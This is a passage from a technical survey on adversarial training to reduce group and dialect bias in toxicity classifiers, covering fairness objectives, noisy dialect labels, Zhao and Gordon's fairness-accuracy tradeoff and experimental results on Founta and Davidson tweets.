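A balanced adversary is stronger at a given λ, so the greater loss of accuracy doesn't mean that balancing is a bad idea. A fair comparison would use models with equally small gaps. Beutel and colleagues say that finer tuning of λ gave better trade-offs.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that helps explain why balance matters. Scaled up to 1,000 comments, it has 50 that belong to the group. Some feature of the representation is present in 20 of those 50 (40%) and in 30 of the other 950 (3%). This difference is large, and a main head that relied on the feature would treat the groups very differently. But only 20 of the 50 comments with the feature belong to the group. An adversary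 trained with the logistic loss gives a 40% chance of membership when the feature is present and 3% when it is absent, so its best guess is always "not in the group", and its guesses don't reveal the difference.

The adversary's probabilities still differ, so the encoder gets some signal to remove the feature. With equal numbers of comments from inside and outside the group, though, the same adversary would output 93% and 38%, so its predicted labels would differ too.

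### An objective for each fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues build the balance into the objective itself. Let q(x) be the adversary's probability that comment x belongs to group A, and let z be 1 if it does and 0 if it belongs to group B. The adversary's average error on any set of n comments is

e = (1/n) · Σ |q(x) − z|

They compute this error separately for each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The adversary is trained to raise a score S, and the encoder to lower it:

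- Demographic parity: S = 1 − [e(A) + e(B)]
- Equal false positive rates: S = 1 − [e(A, non-toxic) + e(B, non-toxic)]
- Equalized odds: S = 2 − [e(A, non-toxic) + e(B, non-toxic) + e(A, toxic) + e(B, toxic)]

Madras and colleagues call the second criterion equal opportunity. An adversary that always answers 50% scores 0 on all three.

The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the unfairness of any main head that uses the representation. This is because an adversary can simply copy the main head, answering "A" when the main head flags a comment and "B" when it does not. In the invented example, the classifier passed 80% of the non-toxic comments about A and flagged 5% of those about B, and the copy gets the group wrong for all of these. Its score for the second criterion is therefore 1 − (0.80 + 0.05) = 0.15, which equals the 15-point gap in false positive rates. The best adversary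 does at least as well as this copy, so if the best adversary's score is near zero, the gap must be too. The same calculation for demographic parity gives 1 − (0.62 + 0.125) = 0.255, the 25.5-point gap in flagging rates.

For equalized odds, the adversary must also receive each comment's toxicity label. A classifier might flag harmless comments more often when they are about group A, but toxic comments more often when they are about group B. To detect both gaps, the adversary must predict A when a harmless comment is flagged and B when a toxic one is.

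On the same kind of census data, each objective tended to give the best accuracy for its own criterion when the required gap was small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They also say average absolute error can be hard to optimize with gradients. Logistic loss with equal numbers of examples from each group is therefore a sensible substitute.

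Their experiments also support giving the adversary the representation rather than only the prediction. They trained encoders on health insurance records with one prediction task, froze them, and trained ordinary classifiers on their outputs for ten new tasks. On nine of the ten, the equalized-odds gap was smaller when the adversary had received the representation than when it had received only the prediction and the true label. This matters to developers who plan to reuse a toxicity encoder, for example to detect threats or spam.

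### Giving the adversary the true label

The simplest way to give the adversary the label along with the representation is to append it as one more input. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, argue that this is too weak, because the label then mostly shifts the adversary's score by a fixed amount. Suppose a feature is high in toxic comments about group A and low in harmless ones, and the reverse for group B. To predict the group, the adversary must treat a high value as evidence for A when the comment is toxic and for B when it is harmless. A linear adversary with the label appended can't do that, and a deeper one has to learn to.

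Han and colleagues instead put an extra layer in front of the adversary. It passes the representation h through one transformation that all comments share and another that is specific to the comment's true label y, and adds the results:

h′ = shared(h) + specific_y(h)

The adversary predicts the group from h′. If even the best adversary fails, the representation contains no information about the group beyond what the label provides. The classifier then satisfies equalized odds, which Han and colleagues call equal opportunity because they apply it to every class. Developers discard the adversary and the extra layer after training.

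They tested this on two tasks other than toxicity detection. The first was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with dialect (AAE or SAE) as the protected attribute. In the training data, 80% of the AAE tweets were happy and 80% of the SAE tweets were sad, so an ordinary classifier learned to use dialect as a clue. The second was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, with groups defined by both gender and whether the person came from a wealthy country. The table shows the fairest models that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on the development data, averaged over five runs. The fairness score is 100 minus an average of the gaps in true positive rates across classes.

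| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Without the label | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Label appended | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Extra layer | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

Any adversary made a big difference on the tweets. Knowing the label added only a small further gain, which on the biographies was within the variation between runs. Appending the label did not clearly improve on leaving it out. The extra layer's better accuracy on the tweets may be partly luck, because the other three adversaries' accuracies had standard deviations of about 10 points, roughly what four runs near 73% and one at chance (50%) would produce. A larger adversary without the label reached 72.5% accuracy with a fairness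 score of 92.0, so high accuracy doesn't depend on the label.

A toxicity classifier has only two labels, so one adversary per label is easy to build. Dropping the adversary for toxic comments gives the harmless-only version that Beutel and colleagues describe. Keeping both is stricter because the encoder must also hide which group a toxic comment attacks, which makes it harder for the classifier to use slurs to detect toxicity. If the main complaint is that the classifier flags harmless comments, the harmless-only adversary is the better starting point. The developers then need to monitor the true positive rates separately, because the training does not constrain them.

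Han and colleagues also tried balancing the groups within each class and found no improvement in any setting. This may not contradict Beutel and colleagues' census result, because the methods differ. Han and colleagues gave rare groups more weight only when updating the adversary, and used equal weights when updating the encoder. Beutel and colleagues balanced the examples themselves, which affects both updates.

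### When the group labels are guesses

Everything so far assumes that the group labels are correct. Crowdworkers can label identity mentions by reading the comment. For dialect, Xia and colleagues knew of no dataset with labels for both toxicity and AAE. Like Sap and colleagues, they inferred dialect with the model used to build the Blodgett corpus. They counted a tweet as AAE if its score was at least 80% and as non-AAE otherwise.

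Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built that model from census data, without any tweets hand-labeled as AAE. They assumed that people's language roughly follows the racial makeup of the areas they tweet from. The score is the share of a tweet's words that the model assigns to the African American category, one of four. A score of 80% is therefore not an 80% chance that a linguist would call the tweet AAE.

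Blodgett and colleagues also designed the 80% threshold to apply to users, who averaged about 210 words each, rather than to single tweets, which have about ten. They considered it impractical to check the tweets by hand, so they looked for known features of AAE instead. "Habitual be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in the tweets of high-scoring users as in the white-aligned tweets. This is good evidence that the scores track AAE across large collections, but weaker evidence about any one tweet.

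In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English (AAE) judge texts from web pages that the model had rated as more likely AAE than anything else. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 30.9% of those between 0.8 and 0.9 and 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The model was trained on tweets and probably does better on them, but a higher threshold does not guarantee cleaner labels outside Twitter.

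Studies disagree about how much wrong group labels reduce fairness. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, randomly flipped group labels in census and criminal-justice data and then trained a model with an adversary. The fairness gaps grew as the share of flipped labels rose from about 1% to 38%. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested 14 classifiers on four datasets with between 10% and 90% of the group labels flipped. Most of the classifiers, including the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, stayed close to equal odds throughout.

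The second result is less reassuring than it looks. When half of the yes-or-no group labels are flipped at random, they carry no information, so they cannot be the reason a classifier is fair. On two of the four datasets, even some ordinary classifiers were roughly fair. Ghosh and colleagues also used a measure that adds the signed gaps in false positive and true positive rates, so two large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

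Both studies flipped labels at random, whereas a dialect model makes systematic errors. If it mistakes rappers' names for AAE, the adversary learns to detect those names and the encoder learns to hide them. Chen and colleagues propose using a small set of correct labels to repair the rest, but their method assumes that the errors don't depend on the text. That assumption holds for noise added deliberately to protect privacy, but not for a dialect model's mistakes.

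Even if the dialect labels were perfect, dialect would still be only a stand-in for race. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the same dialect model with other bias-reduction methods. They found that reducing dialect bias did not reduce the classifiers' tendency to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), recommends using dialect labels from human annotators, or bias measures that need no dialect labels, instead of inferred dialect.

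### Taking the group labels from a smaller or separate dataset

Human labels are expensive, but the adversary may not need many, because it can train on a different set of comments from the main head. The two sets can overlap or be completely separate. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tested the limits of this approach in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*.

One of their tests, on hate speech, used about 31,000 English training tweets from the corpus of Huang and colleagues. The protected attribute was whether the tweet's author was above or below the median age, because age had produced the largest unfairness in earlier work. They compared adversaries that had age labels for 100%, 50%, 10% and 0.1% of the tweets. The trade-off between accuracy and the gap in true positive rates was about the same for the first three, and nearly as good with 0.1%.

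The result for 10% is plausible and useful. The result for 0.1% is harder to explain, since 31 tweets are hardly enough for an adversary to learn how age affects language. On the happy and sad tweets, using 1% of the labels, or 1,000 tweets, gave a clearly worse trade-off than using 10%. Part of the improvement on hate speech may therefore come from the adversary disrupting training rather than removing age information. A run with shuffled age labels would test this.

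Labels from a different dataset worked less well. Han and colleagues used the hate speech tweets, labeled by author race (white or other), to train the adversary for the sentiment classifier, whose groups were AAE and SAE. Some models cut the gap by about half with little loss of accuracy, but the overall trade-off was worse than with correct labels for 1% of the sentiment data. A small sample of labels from the platform where the classifier will run is therefore likely to be more useful than a large set from elsewhere.

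A separate dataset often lacks toxicity labels, so developers cannot select its harmless comments or give the adversary the true label. When Xia and colleagues used a sample of the Blodgett corpus to measure false positives, they assumed that every tweet was harmless. As a check, they searched for 20 hate speech terms and found at least one in about 2% of the tweets, compared with about 20% in the hate speech datasets. Developers who accept that assumption can train a harmless-only adversary on such tweets, which partly gets around the missing labels.

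The African American English (AAE) tweets and the non-AAE tweets should come from the same corpus. If each group came from a different source, the adversary could predict the group by identifying the source, and the encoder would learn to remove information about the source instead of the dialect.

The following table gives a starting point for each goal. In every row, the main head still trains on all comments with toxicity labels.

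| Goal | What the adversary predicts | What the adversary trains on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal flagging rates (demographic parity) | The group | All comments with group labels, in equal numbers per group |
| Equal false positive rates | The group | Non-toxic comments only, in equal numbers per group |
| Equal true positive rates | The group | Toxic comments only, in equal numbers per group |
| Equalized odds | The group, given the true toxicity label | Toxic and non-toxic comments, with the groups balanced within each |
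| Fewer false alarms on AAE | The dialect, labeled by people if possible | Harmless AAE and non-AAE tweets from one source |

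## Why removing group information can cost accuracy

If an adversary makes the classifier flag the same share of each group's comments when the proportion that is toxic differs between groups, some of those decisions must be wrong. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on how many.

### The theorem and its proof

Let p_A and p_B be the two groups' base rates. Let e_A and e_B be the classifier's error rates, meaning the share of each group's comments that it gets wrong in either direction. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

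e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

The proof has three steps:

1. Within a group, the flagging rate r can differ from the base rate p only if the classifier makes errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments are toxic and the classifier flags 200. It has missed at least 100 toxic comments, and more if any of its flags are false alarms. So the group's error rate is at least |p − r|.
2. Under demographic parity, r is the same for both groups. So e_A ≥ |p_A − r| and e_B ≥ |p_B − r|.
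3. Think of p_A, r and p_B as points on a line. Going from p_A to p_B by way of r is at least as long as going directly, so |p_A − r| + |p_B − r| ≥ |p_A − p_B|. Combining this with step 2 gives the theorem.

It follows that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the gap in base rates.

In the invented example from the first section, 30% of the 1,000 comments about group A and 10% of the 1,000 comments about group B were toxic. The table shows what happens if a classifier ranks the comments perfectly but must flag the same share of each group.

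| Share flagged | Errors on A | Errors on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 200 toxic comments missed | None |
| 20% | 100 toxic comments missed | 100 false alarms |
| 30% | None | 200 false alarms |

There are 200 errors in 2,000 comments each time, so accuracy can't exceed 90%. The proof holds for any encoder, adversary and λ, so a better architecture can't raise this limit.

If the groups differ in size, the overall error can be much lower, because the classifier can make all its errors on the smaller group. The minimum overall error is the smaller group's share of the comments times the gap in base rates. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can therefore stay small while the error for a minority group is large.

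### The limit for Civil Comments and the Founta tweets

In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) counted the 405,130 Civil Comments with identity labels. They treated a comment as mentioning an identity if at least one annotator thought it did.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 | 14.95% |
| Mentions none | 12,202 | 166,694 | 6.82% |

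If a classifier flagged both kinds of comment at the same rate, its error rates on the two kinds would add up to at least 8.1 percentage points, so at least one of them would be 4.1% or higher. Its overall error rate would be at least 3.6%.

Of these comments, 11.4% are toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports a lower share, 7.99%, for all 1,999,516 comments in the dataset. If toxic and harmless comments in the full dataset each mentioned identities as often as they do here, the gap in base rates would be about 6 points instead of 8.

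The gap is wider for some single identities. Duchêne and colleagues report that 28.3% of the 12,062 comments mentioning homosexual people were toxic, compared with roughly 11% of the other comments with identity labels. For parity between these two sets, the error rates on them would have to add up to about 17 percentage points. The comments about homosexual people make up less than 3% of the total, so the overall error rate could be as low as half a percentage point if all the errors fell on them, but the classifier would then miss more than half of the toxic comments that mention homosexual people.

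For dialect, the gap may be much larger. In Xia and colleagues' Founta test set, 71% of the AAE tweets had toxic labels. If we assume a rate of 30% for the other tweets, the two groups' error rates would sum to at least 41 percentage points, so one group's error rate would be at least 20.5%. This calculation assumes the labels are correct, which is doubtful for AAE.

### Partial removal

Adversarial training rarely achieves exact parity, and the limit gets weaker as the remaining gap grows. Zhao and Gordon show that

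e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − (gap in flagging rates)

When the base rates are 30% and 10% and a classifier's flagging rates differ by 15 points, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 5 points. If the flagging rates differ by 20 points or more, the theorem's minimum is zero.

A similar inequality applies to the representation, with the total variation distance between the two groups' representations in place of the gap in flagging rates. This distance is the largest gap that any yes-or-no rule based on the representation could produce. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training an attacker, a new classifier that predicts the group from the finished representation. When the groups are the same size, the distance is twice the amount by which the best attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%.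 For the Civil Comments gap of 8.1 points, the limit falls to zero when the best attacker is right about 54% of the time. So if an attacker does better than that on a finished encoder, the theorem can't explain a loss of accuracy.

### Why real losses don't match the limit

The theorem sets a minimum for the total number of errors, not for the number that the adversary adds. An ordinary classifier may already exceed that minimum, as in Zhao and Gordon's own experiment. They predicted high income from census data, where the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 points.

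| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in predicted high-income rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

Even without an adversary, the errors summed to 27.5 points, well above 19.7. The results are consistent with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon say, but the theorem did not rule out reaching parity here without increasing the errors.

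Looking at individual decisions gives a better estimate of the loss in accuracy. Suppose a classifier outputs the correct probability that each comment is toxic. It makes the fewest expected errors by flagging every comment above 50%. To reach parity, it has to reverse some of these decisions. Passing a comment that is 60% likely to be toxic raises expected errors from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas passing one that is 95% likely to be toxic raises them from 0.05 to 0.95. The classifier can reverse the least certain decisions first, so the first steps towards parity add few expected errors and later ones add more.

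*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that the best possible trade-offs come from rules that set a separate probability threshold for each group. For some fairness measures, the best rule can also have an upper threshold. The best trade-off depends on the population, the weight given to each type of error and the fairness measure, but not on the technique, so adversarial training can at most match it.

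*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best trade-off from data in which each example has a probability C instead of a yes-or-no label. A rule that flags comments when C is at least the group's threshold α has the error

π + E[(1 − 2C) · 1(C ≥ α)]

where π is the overall base rate, E is the average over all comments, and the last factor is 1 for flagged comments and 0 for the rest. Civil Comments has something close to C, because its toxicity score is the share of annotators who found the comment toxic. Developers could use it to estimate how much accuracy parity has to cost before they train an adversary.

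In the last row of the census table, raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points but increased the overall error by 3.5 points. Reversing the decisions about 0.4% of one group would have narrowed the gap by the same amount and added at most 0.4 points to that group's error. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the training and not from the fairness goal.

### Equalized odds

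The theorem doesn't apply to equalized odds. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for every group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) treat this as a reason to prefer criteria that use the true labels, because a criterion that ignores them forces errors whenever group and label are correlated.

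Real classifiers can still lose accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that if a model can't improve on the group it serves worst, it can equalize the error rates only by doing worse on the other group. In the invented example, the false positive rate was 20% for group A and 5% for group B, with equal true positive rates. If the classifier can't do better on A, matching the rates means raising B's to 20%. This adds 135 false positives for B and lowers overall accuracy from 86.75% to 80%.

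There are cases with no cost, but they are narrow. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) works out the conditions when the classifier relies on a single feature that follows a bell curve within each group and class. The most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity for every weighting of the two kinds of error only if three things hold:

- Both groups have the same base rate.
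- The toxic and harmless curves are equally far apart in both groups, relative to their spread.
- The ratio between the spreads of the two curves is the same in both groups.

The base rate matters for borderline comments. If two comments contain equally strong evidence of toxicity, the one from the group with the higher base rate is more likely to be toxic, so the most accurate classifier flags that group's comments more readily. The base rates differ in both Civil Comments and the Twitter data.

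Researchers disagree about how large the cost is. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, says that criteria based on error rates often cost little or no accuracy, whereas demographic parity tends to reduce it. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that when the features don't fully determine the label, there are datasets on which no predictor with equal true positive rates across groups can have better than trivial accuracy. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive an upper limit on accuracy that depends on how much unfairness is allowed and how much the groups differ statistically. These results are compatible. The cost should be small if the classifier can judge both groups' comments about equally well, and large if one group's comments are much harder to judge.

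In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) measured which groups do worse under exact equalized odds, using two income datasets and one criminal-justice dataset. They computed the best decisions that a trained model's scores allowed, judged by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, only the easier-to-predict group did worse. A toxicity classifier that does poorly on AAE would therefore need better data or a better model to improve there.

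### Asking for both criteria at once

If the rate of toxic comments differs between groups, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its predictions are unrelated to whether a comment is toxic. Developers could try to satisfy both by training one adversary on all comments and another within each toxicity label, but if they succeeded, the classifier could no longer detect toxicity.

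Under equalized odds, the groups share a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR), so a group with base rate p has the flagging rate

FPR + p · (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting one group's flagging rate from the other's gives

gap in flagging rates = gap in base rates · |TPR − FPR|

In the invented example, equalized odds with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% left a 15-point gap in flagging rates between the groups. That gap is the 20-point difference in their toxicity rates multiplied by 0.75, the difference between the TPR and the FPR. Closing it while keeping equalized odds requires the TPR to equal the FPR, so the classifier would flag toxic and harmless comments at the same rate.

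Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, also conclude that when base rates differ between groups, only a random classifier satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds. In their hypothetical mortgage example, a bank preselects 30% of the applicants who will repay and 30% of those who won't, in both groups. This selection meets both criteria but doesn't help the bank identify who will repay.

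Matsui Smola and Smola extend the result from decisions to representations. If an encoder hides the group both overall and within each class, its output contains no information about the label. They also give a minimum error for any classifier that satisfies equalized odds:

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − gap in flagging rates / gap in base rates)

Here p is the overall base rate, 20% in the example. The minimum error is 5% when the flagging rates differ by 15 points, 15% when they differ by 5 points, and 20% when they are equal. A classifier that flagged nothing would also have an error of 20%.

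Approximate fairness is more affordable. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in flagging rates + larger error-rate gap) / gap in base rates

For a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the two gaps on the right must sum to at least 6.1 points given the Civil Comments gap of 8.1 points. With the assumed 41-point gap for the Founta tweets, they would have to sum to about 31 points. When Matsui Smola and Smola trained adversarial encoders and two other kinds of fair encoder on their three datasets, most of the classifiers were well below this limit, so they lost more predictive power than the fairness criteria required.

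### When the labels are wrong

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the annotators. If annotators marked harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a classifier that stops copying their mistakes will appear to lose accuracy. The following table uses invented numbers for 1,000 AAE tweets, of which 200 are actually toxic. The annotators marked those 200 as toxic, along with 160 harmless ones.

| Tweets | Number | Flagged without adversary | Flagged with adversary |
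| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic, labeled toxic | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| Harmless, labeled toxic | 160 | 110 | 30 |
| Harmless, labeled harmless | 640 | 40 | 35 |
| **Accuracy against the labels** | | **89.0%** | **80.5%** |
| **True accuracy** | | **83.0%** | **90.5%** |

Training with the adversary raises the classifier's true accuracy by 7.5 points, even though its measured accuracy falls by 8.5 points. The true false positive rate falls from 18.8% to 8.1%, but the measured rate falls only from 6.3% to 5.5% because it is calculated from just the 640 tweets labeled harmless.

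Wrong labels also inflate the limit from Zhao and Gordon's theorem. In this example, the labeled base rate is 36%, but the true one is 20%. If 20% of SAE tweets were toxic and correctly labeled, the theorem would require errors summing to at least 16 points when measured against the labels, but none when measured against the truth. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the accuracy that parity appears to lose on the Founta tweets.

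The same argument could be used to excuse any loss of accuracy, so it needs checking. Developers can take a sample of the AAE tweets that only one of the two classifiers flags and ask people who know the dialect to relabel them. In the invented example, most of the tweets that the classifier stopped flagging would be harmless. If most turned out to be toxic, the loss of accuracy would be real.

Correcting the training labels may avoid the trade-off. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites studies in which accounting for bias in existing data, or collecting more data, improved both accuracy and fairness. Zhou and colleagues propose automatically correcting toxicity labels, taking each tweet's dialect into account.

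### When the test data differ from the training data

Even with correct labels, the measured loss of accuracy depends on how often group and toxicity go together in the test data. In another invented example, the wording settles whether 60% of comments are toxic, and an ordinary classifier guesses the other 40% from the group. That guess is right 80% of the time in the training data. If an adversary removes the group information, the classifier has to rely on weaker clues in the wording, which are right 60% of the time.

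| Test data | Accuracy without adversary | Accuracy with adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pattern as the training data | 92% | 84% |
| Balanced, so the group says nothing about toxicity | 80% | 84% |

The same adversary lowers accuracy by 8 points on one test set and raises it by 4 on the other. Han and colleagues saw a similar gain in 2021 on balanced test tweets, a result described in a later section. A gain on balanced data shows that the classifier had been using the group as a shortcut, but the classifier may not be more accurate on a website where the shortcut still works.

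The most useful test set therefore resembles the comments the classifier will score, and this matters for fairness as well as accuracy. Lechner and colleagues prove that no fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity on every possible mix of comments, unless the classifier gives every comment the same answer. An encoder that hides identity mentions in news comments may not produce equal flagging rates on a gaming forum.

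The share of toxic comments in the test data also affects how serious a loss of accuracy is. In Surana's sample of Civil Comments, 8% of comments were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 92% accurate. Surana's DistilBERT model was 94.65% accurate, which is 2.65 points better, so losing one point would remove more than a third of that advantage. On a balanced test set, where flagging nothing scores 50%, a classifier with 80% accuracy would lose only a thirtieth of its advantage if its accuracy fell by one point.

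## Results when the adversary predicts the writer's dialect or demographics

Xia and colleagues trained a hate speech classifier for tweets against an adversary that predicted whether each tweet was in African American English (AAE). The classifier wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets when trained on the Founta data, but not when trained on the Davidson data. Later studies with stronger encoders found much the same difference between the two datasets.

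### The experiment

The encoder was a one-layer LSTM that reads each tweet in both directions. The main head and the adversary were small two-layer networks, and the dialect labels came from the Blodgett model. Xia and colleagues used ten rounds of alternating updates, with two passes through the data for each side per round. In the encoder's passes, the loss was

α · L_tox + (1 − α) · L_50/50

where L_50/50 measures how far the adversary's output is from 50/50. Here α is the weight on the toxicity loss, so a *small* α means a strong adversary, the reverse of λ. Xia and colleagues chose α = 0.05, which gives fooling the adversary 19 times the weight of detecting toxicity. With a large α the model overfitted and its validation accuracy dropped sharply, and with α near zero it did badly even on the training data. A ratio of 19 to 1 is probably less extreme than it looks, because the encoder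 starts as a working classifier and the 50/50 target stops pushing once the adversary is at chance.

The baseline was the architecture Sap and colleagues used, without an adversary. For both models, Xia and colleagues kept the version with the lowest false positive rate on validation data. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Founta, no adversary | Founta, adversary | Davidson, no adversary | Davidson, adversary |
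| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 81.18 | 80.27 | 91.90 | 90.68 |
| Macro F1 | 66.15 | 66.80 | 75.15 | 76.05 |
| AAE test tweets wrongly labeled offensive | 20.94 | 17.69 | 38.27 | 42.59 |
| AAE test tweets wrongly labeled hateful | 3.23 | 2.60 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| Blodgett tweets labeled offensive | 16.44 | 14.29 | 23.68 | 24.34 |
| Blodgett tweets labeled hateful | 5.03 | 4.52 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

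On the Founta data, the adversary lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and cut the rate of false "offensive" labels on AAE test tweets by 3.3 points. Macro F1 rose slightly. It can rise while accuracy falls because it averages the scores for each class, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones.

The Blodgett result is more reliable than the Founta result because it rests on 20,000 AAE tweets. All of them are assumed harmless, so a drop from 16.44% to 14.29% means about 430 fewer false alarms. The Founta test set has far fewer AAE tweets, possibly as few as 277, the smallest total consistent with both of its percentages. With that total, the improvement would be nine tweets. Other test sets have even fewer AAE tweets. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), which tests other remedies, had 117 in its Founta test set, and annotators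 had marked only 17 of them non-toxic.

### Why it failed on the Davidson tweets

Xia and colleagues blame the test set, in which only 49 AAE tweets were labeled harmless. They consider that too few to show how well the method works.

The false positive rates in the table can't have been calculated from those 49 tweets alone, because neither 38.27% nor 42.59% of 49 is a whole number. They match 62 and 69 tweets out of 162, so the rate probably covers every AAE tweet not labeled "offensive", including those labeled "hate speech". If so, the apparent harm is seven tweets, some of which may be hateful tweets that the model classified as "offensive" instead.

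So the rise on the test set means little. But the test set's small size doesn't explain why the classifier also failed to improve on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets. The training data are a more likely cause. If nearly all the AAE tweets in training are labeled toxic, the encoder has few harmless examples from which to learn to tell harmless AAE from toxic AAE, and removing information about dialect also removes much of the information that predicts the label.

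Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found the same failure with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They trained each classifier three times and measured false positives on 20,000 Blodgett tweets. They had checked a sample of these tweets by hand and found 93% clearly non-toxic. On the Davidson data, the adversary raised the false positive rate from 21.2% to 22.5% and lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 91.1%.

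Jin and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with the adversary on the Founta tweets, discarded both heads, and then trained the encoder with a new head on the Davidson tweets, without an adversary. The false positive rate was 18.8%, compared with 21.0% when the Founta stage had no adversary, and accuracy was 91.2%. This suggests that developers whose own data contain almost no harmless AAE could do the adversarial training on another dataset first. But this did not always help. When they used one half of the Founta tweets for the first stage and the other half for the second, the resulting classifier had a higher false positive rate (28.9%) than one trained on the second half alone (26.4%).

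### How far the training can go

Xia and colleagues found that the adversary's accuracy on validation data fell by 2 to 10 points during training, depending on the dataset, so the encoder lost only some of its dialect information. After six epochs (passes through the data) on the Davidson tweets and eight on the Founta tweets, the classifier's accuracy collapsed. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that dialect information can't be removed completely without damaging hate speech detection.

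Another possible reason is the training procedure. Because 95% of the loss depends on fooling the adversary, the encoder can lower its loss by discarding information indiscriminately. Giving the adversary less weight might have removed more before the collapse. Either way, developers need to save the model after each epoch and choose among the saved versions. Even before the collapse, the versions with lower false positive rates often had lower accuracy.

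Adding more adversaries, as in the original alternating procedure, hid the dialect better but did not reliably reduce false positives or improve accuracy. Removing more dialect information from the representation therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions.

### Whether the gap between dialects closed

Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE tweets, so the change in the gap between AAE and other tweets is unknown. If the rate for other tweets fell by as much, the gap did not change. Sap and colleagues' classifier had a rate of about 4.5% on white-aligned tweets. If the rate for other tweets stayed at that level, the gap narrowed only from about 16 points to about 13.

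The classifier may also simply be flagging fewer tweets of every kind. Raising the threshold would lower false positives too, without an adversary or dialect labels. A fair test would raise the baseline's threshold until its false positive rate on AAE tweets was also 17.69%, and then compare how much abuse each classifier missed. Xia and colleagues don't make this comparison. The threshold matters in deployed systems too. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as SAE text on average, and argues that the more worrying harm comes from the seemingly neutral threshold people then apply.

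Jin and colleagues partly answer this objection. They set each classifier's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal, so a classifier can't look better just by flagging fewer tweets. With half of the Founta tweets, the adversary cut the false positive rate on the Blodgett tweets from 26.4% to 22.9%, a drop of about three times the standard deviation between runs. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.3%. The false positive rate on the ordinary test set therefore rose slightly, from about 24.3% to 24.7%, because at such a threshold it is roughly 100% minus the accuracy. So the adversary seems to have changed how the classifier treated AAE in particular, which is the best evidence so far that the method can reduce dialect bias. But this doesn't measure the gap directly, because the AAE tweets and the ordinary test tweets came from different collections.

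### A test that measured both dialects

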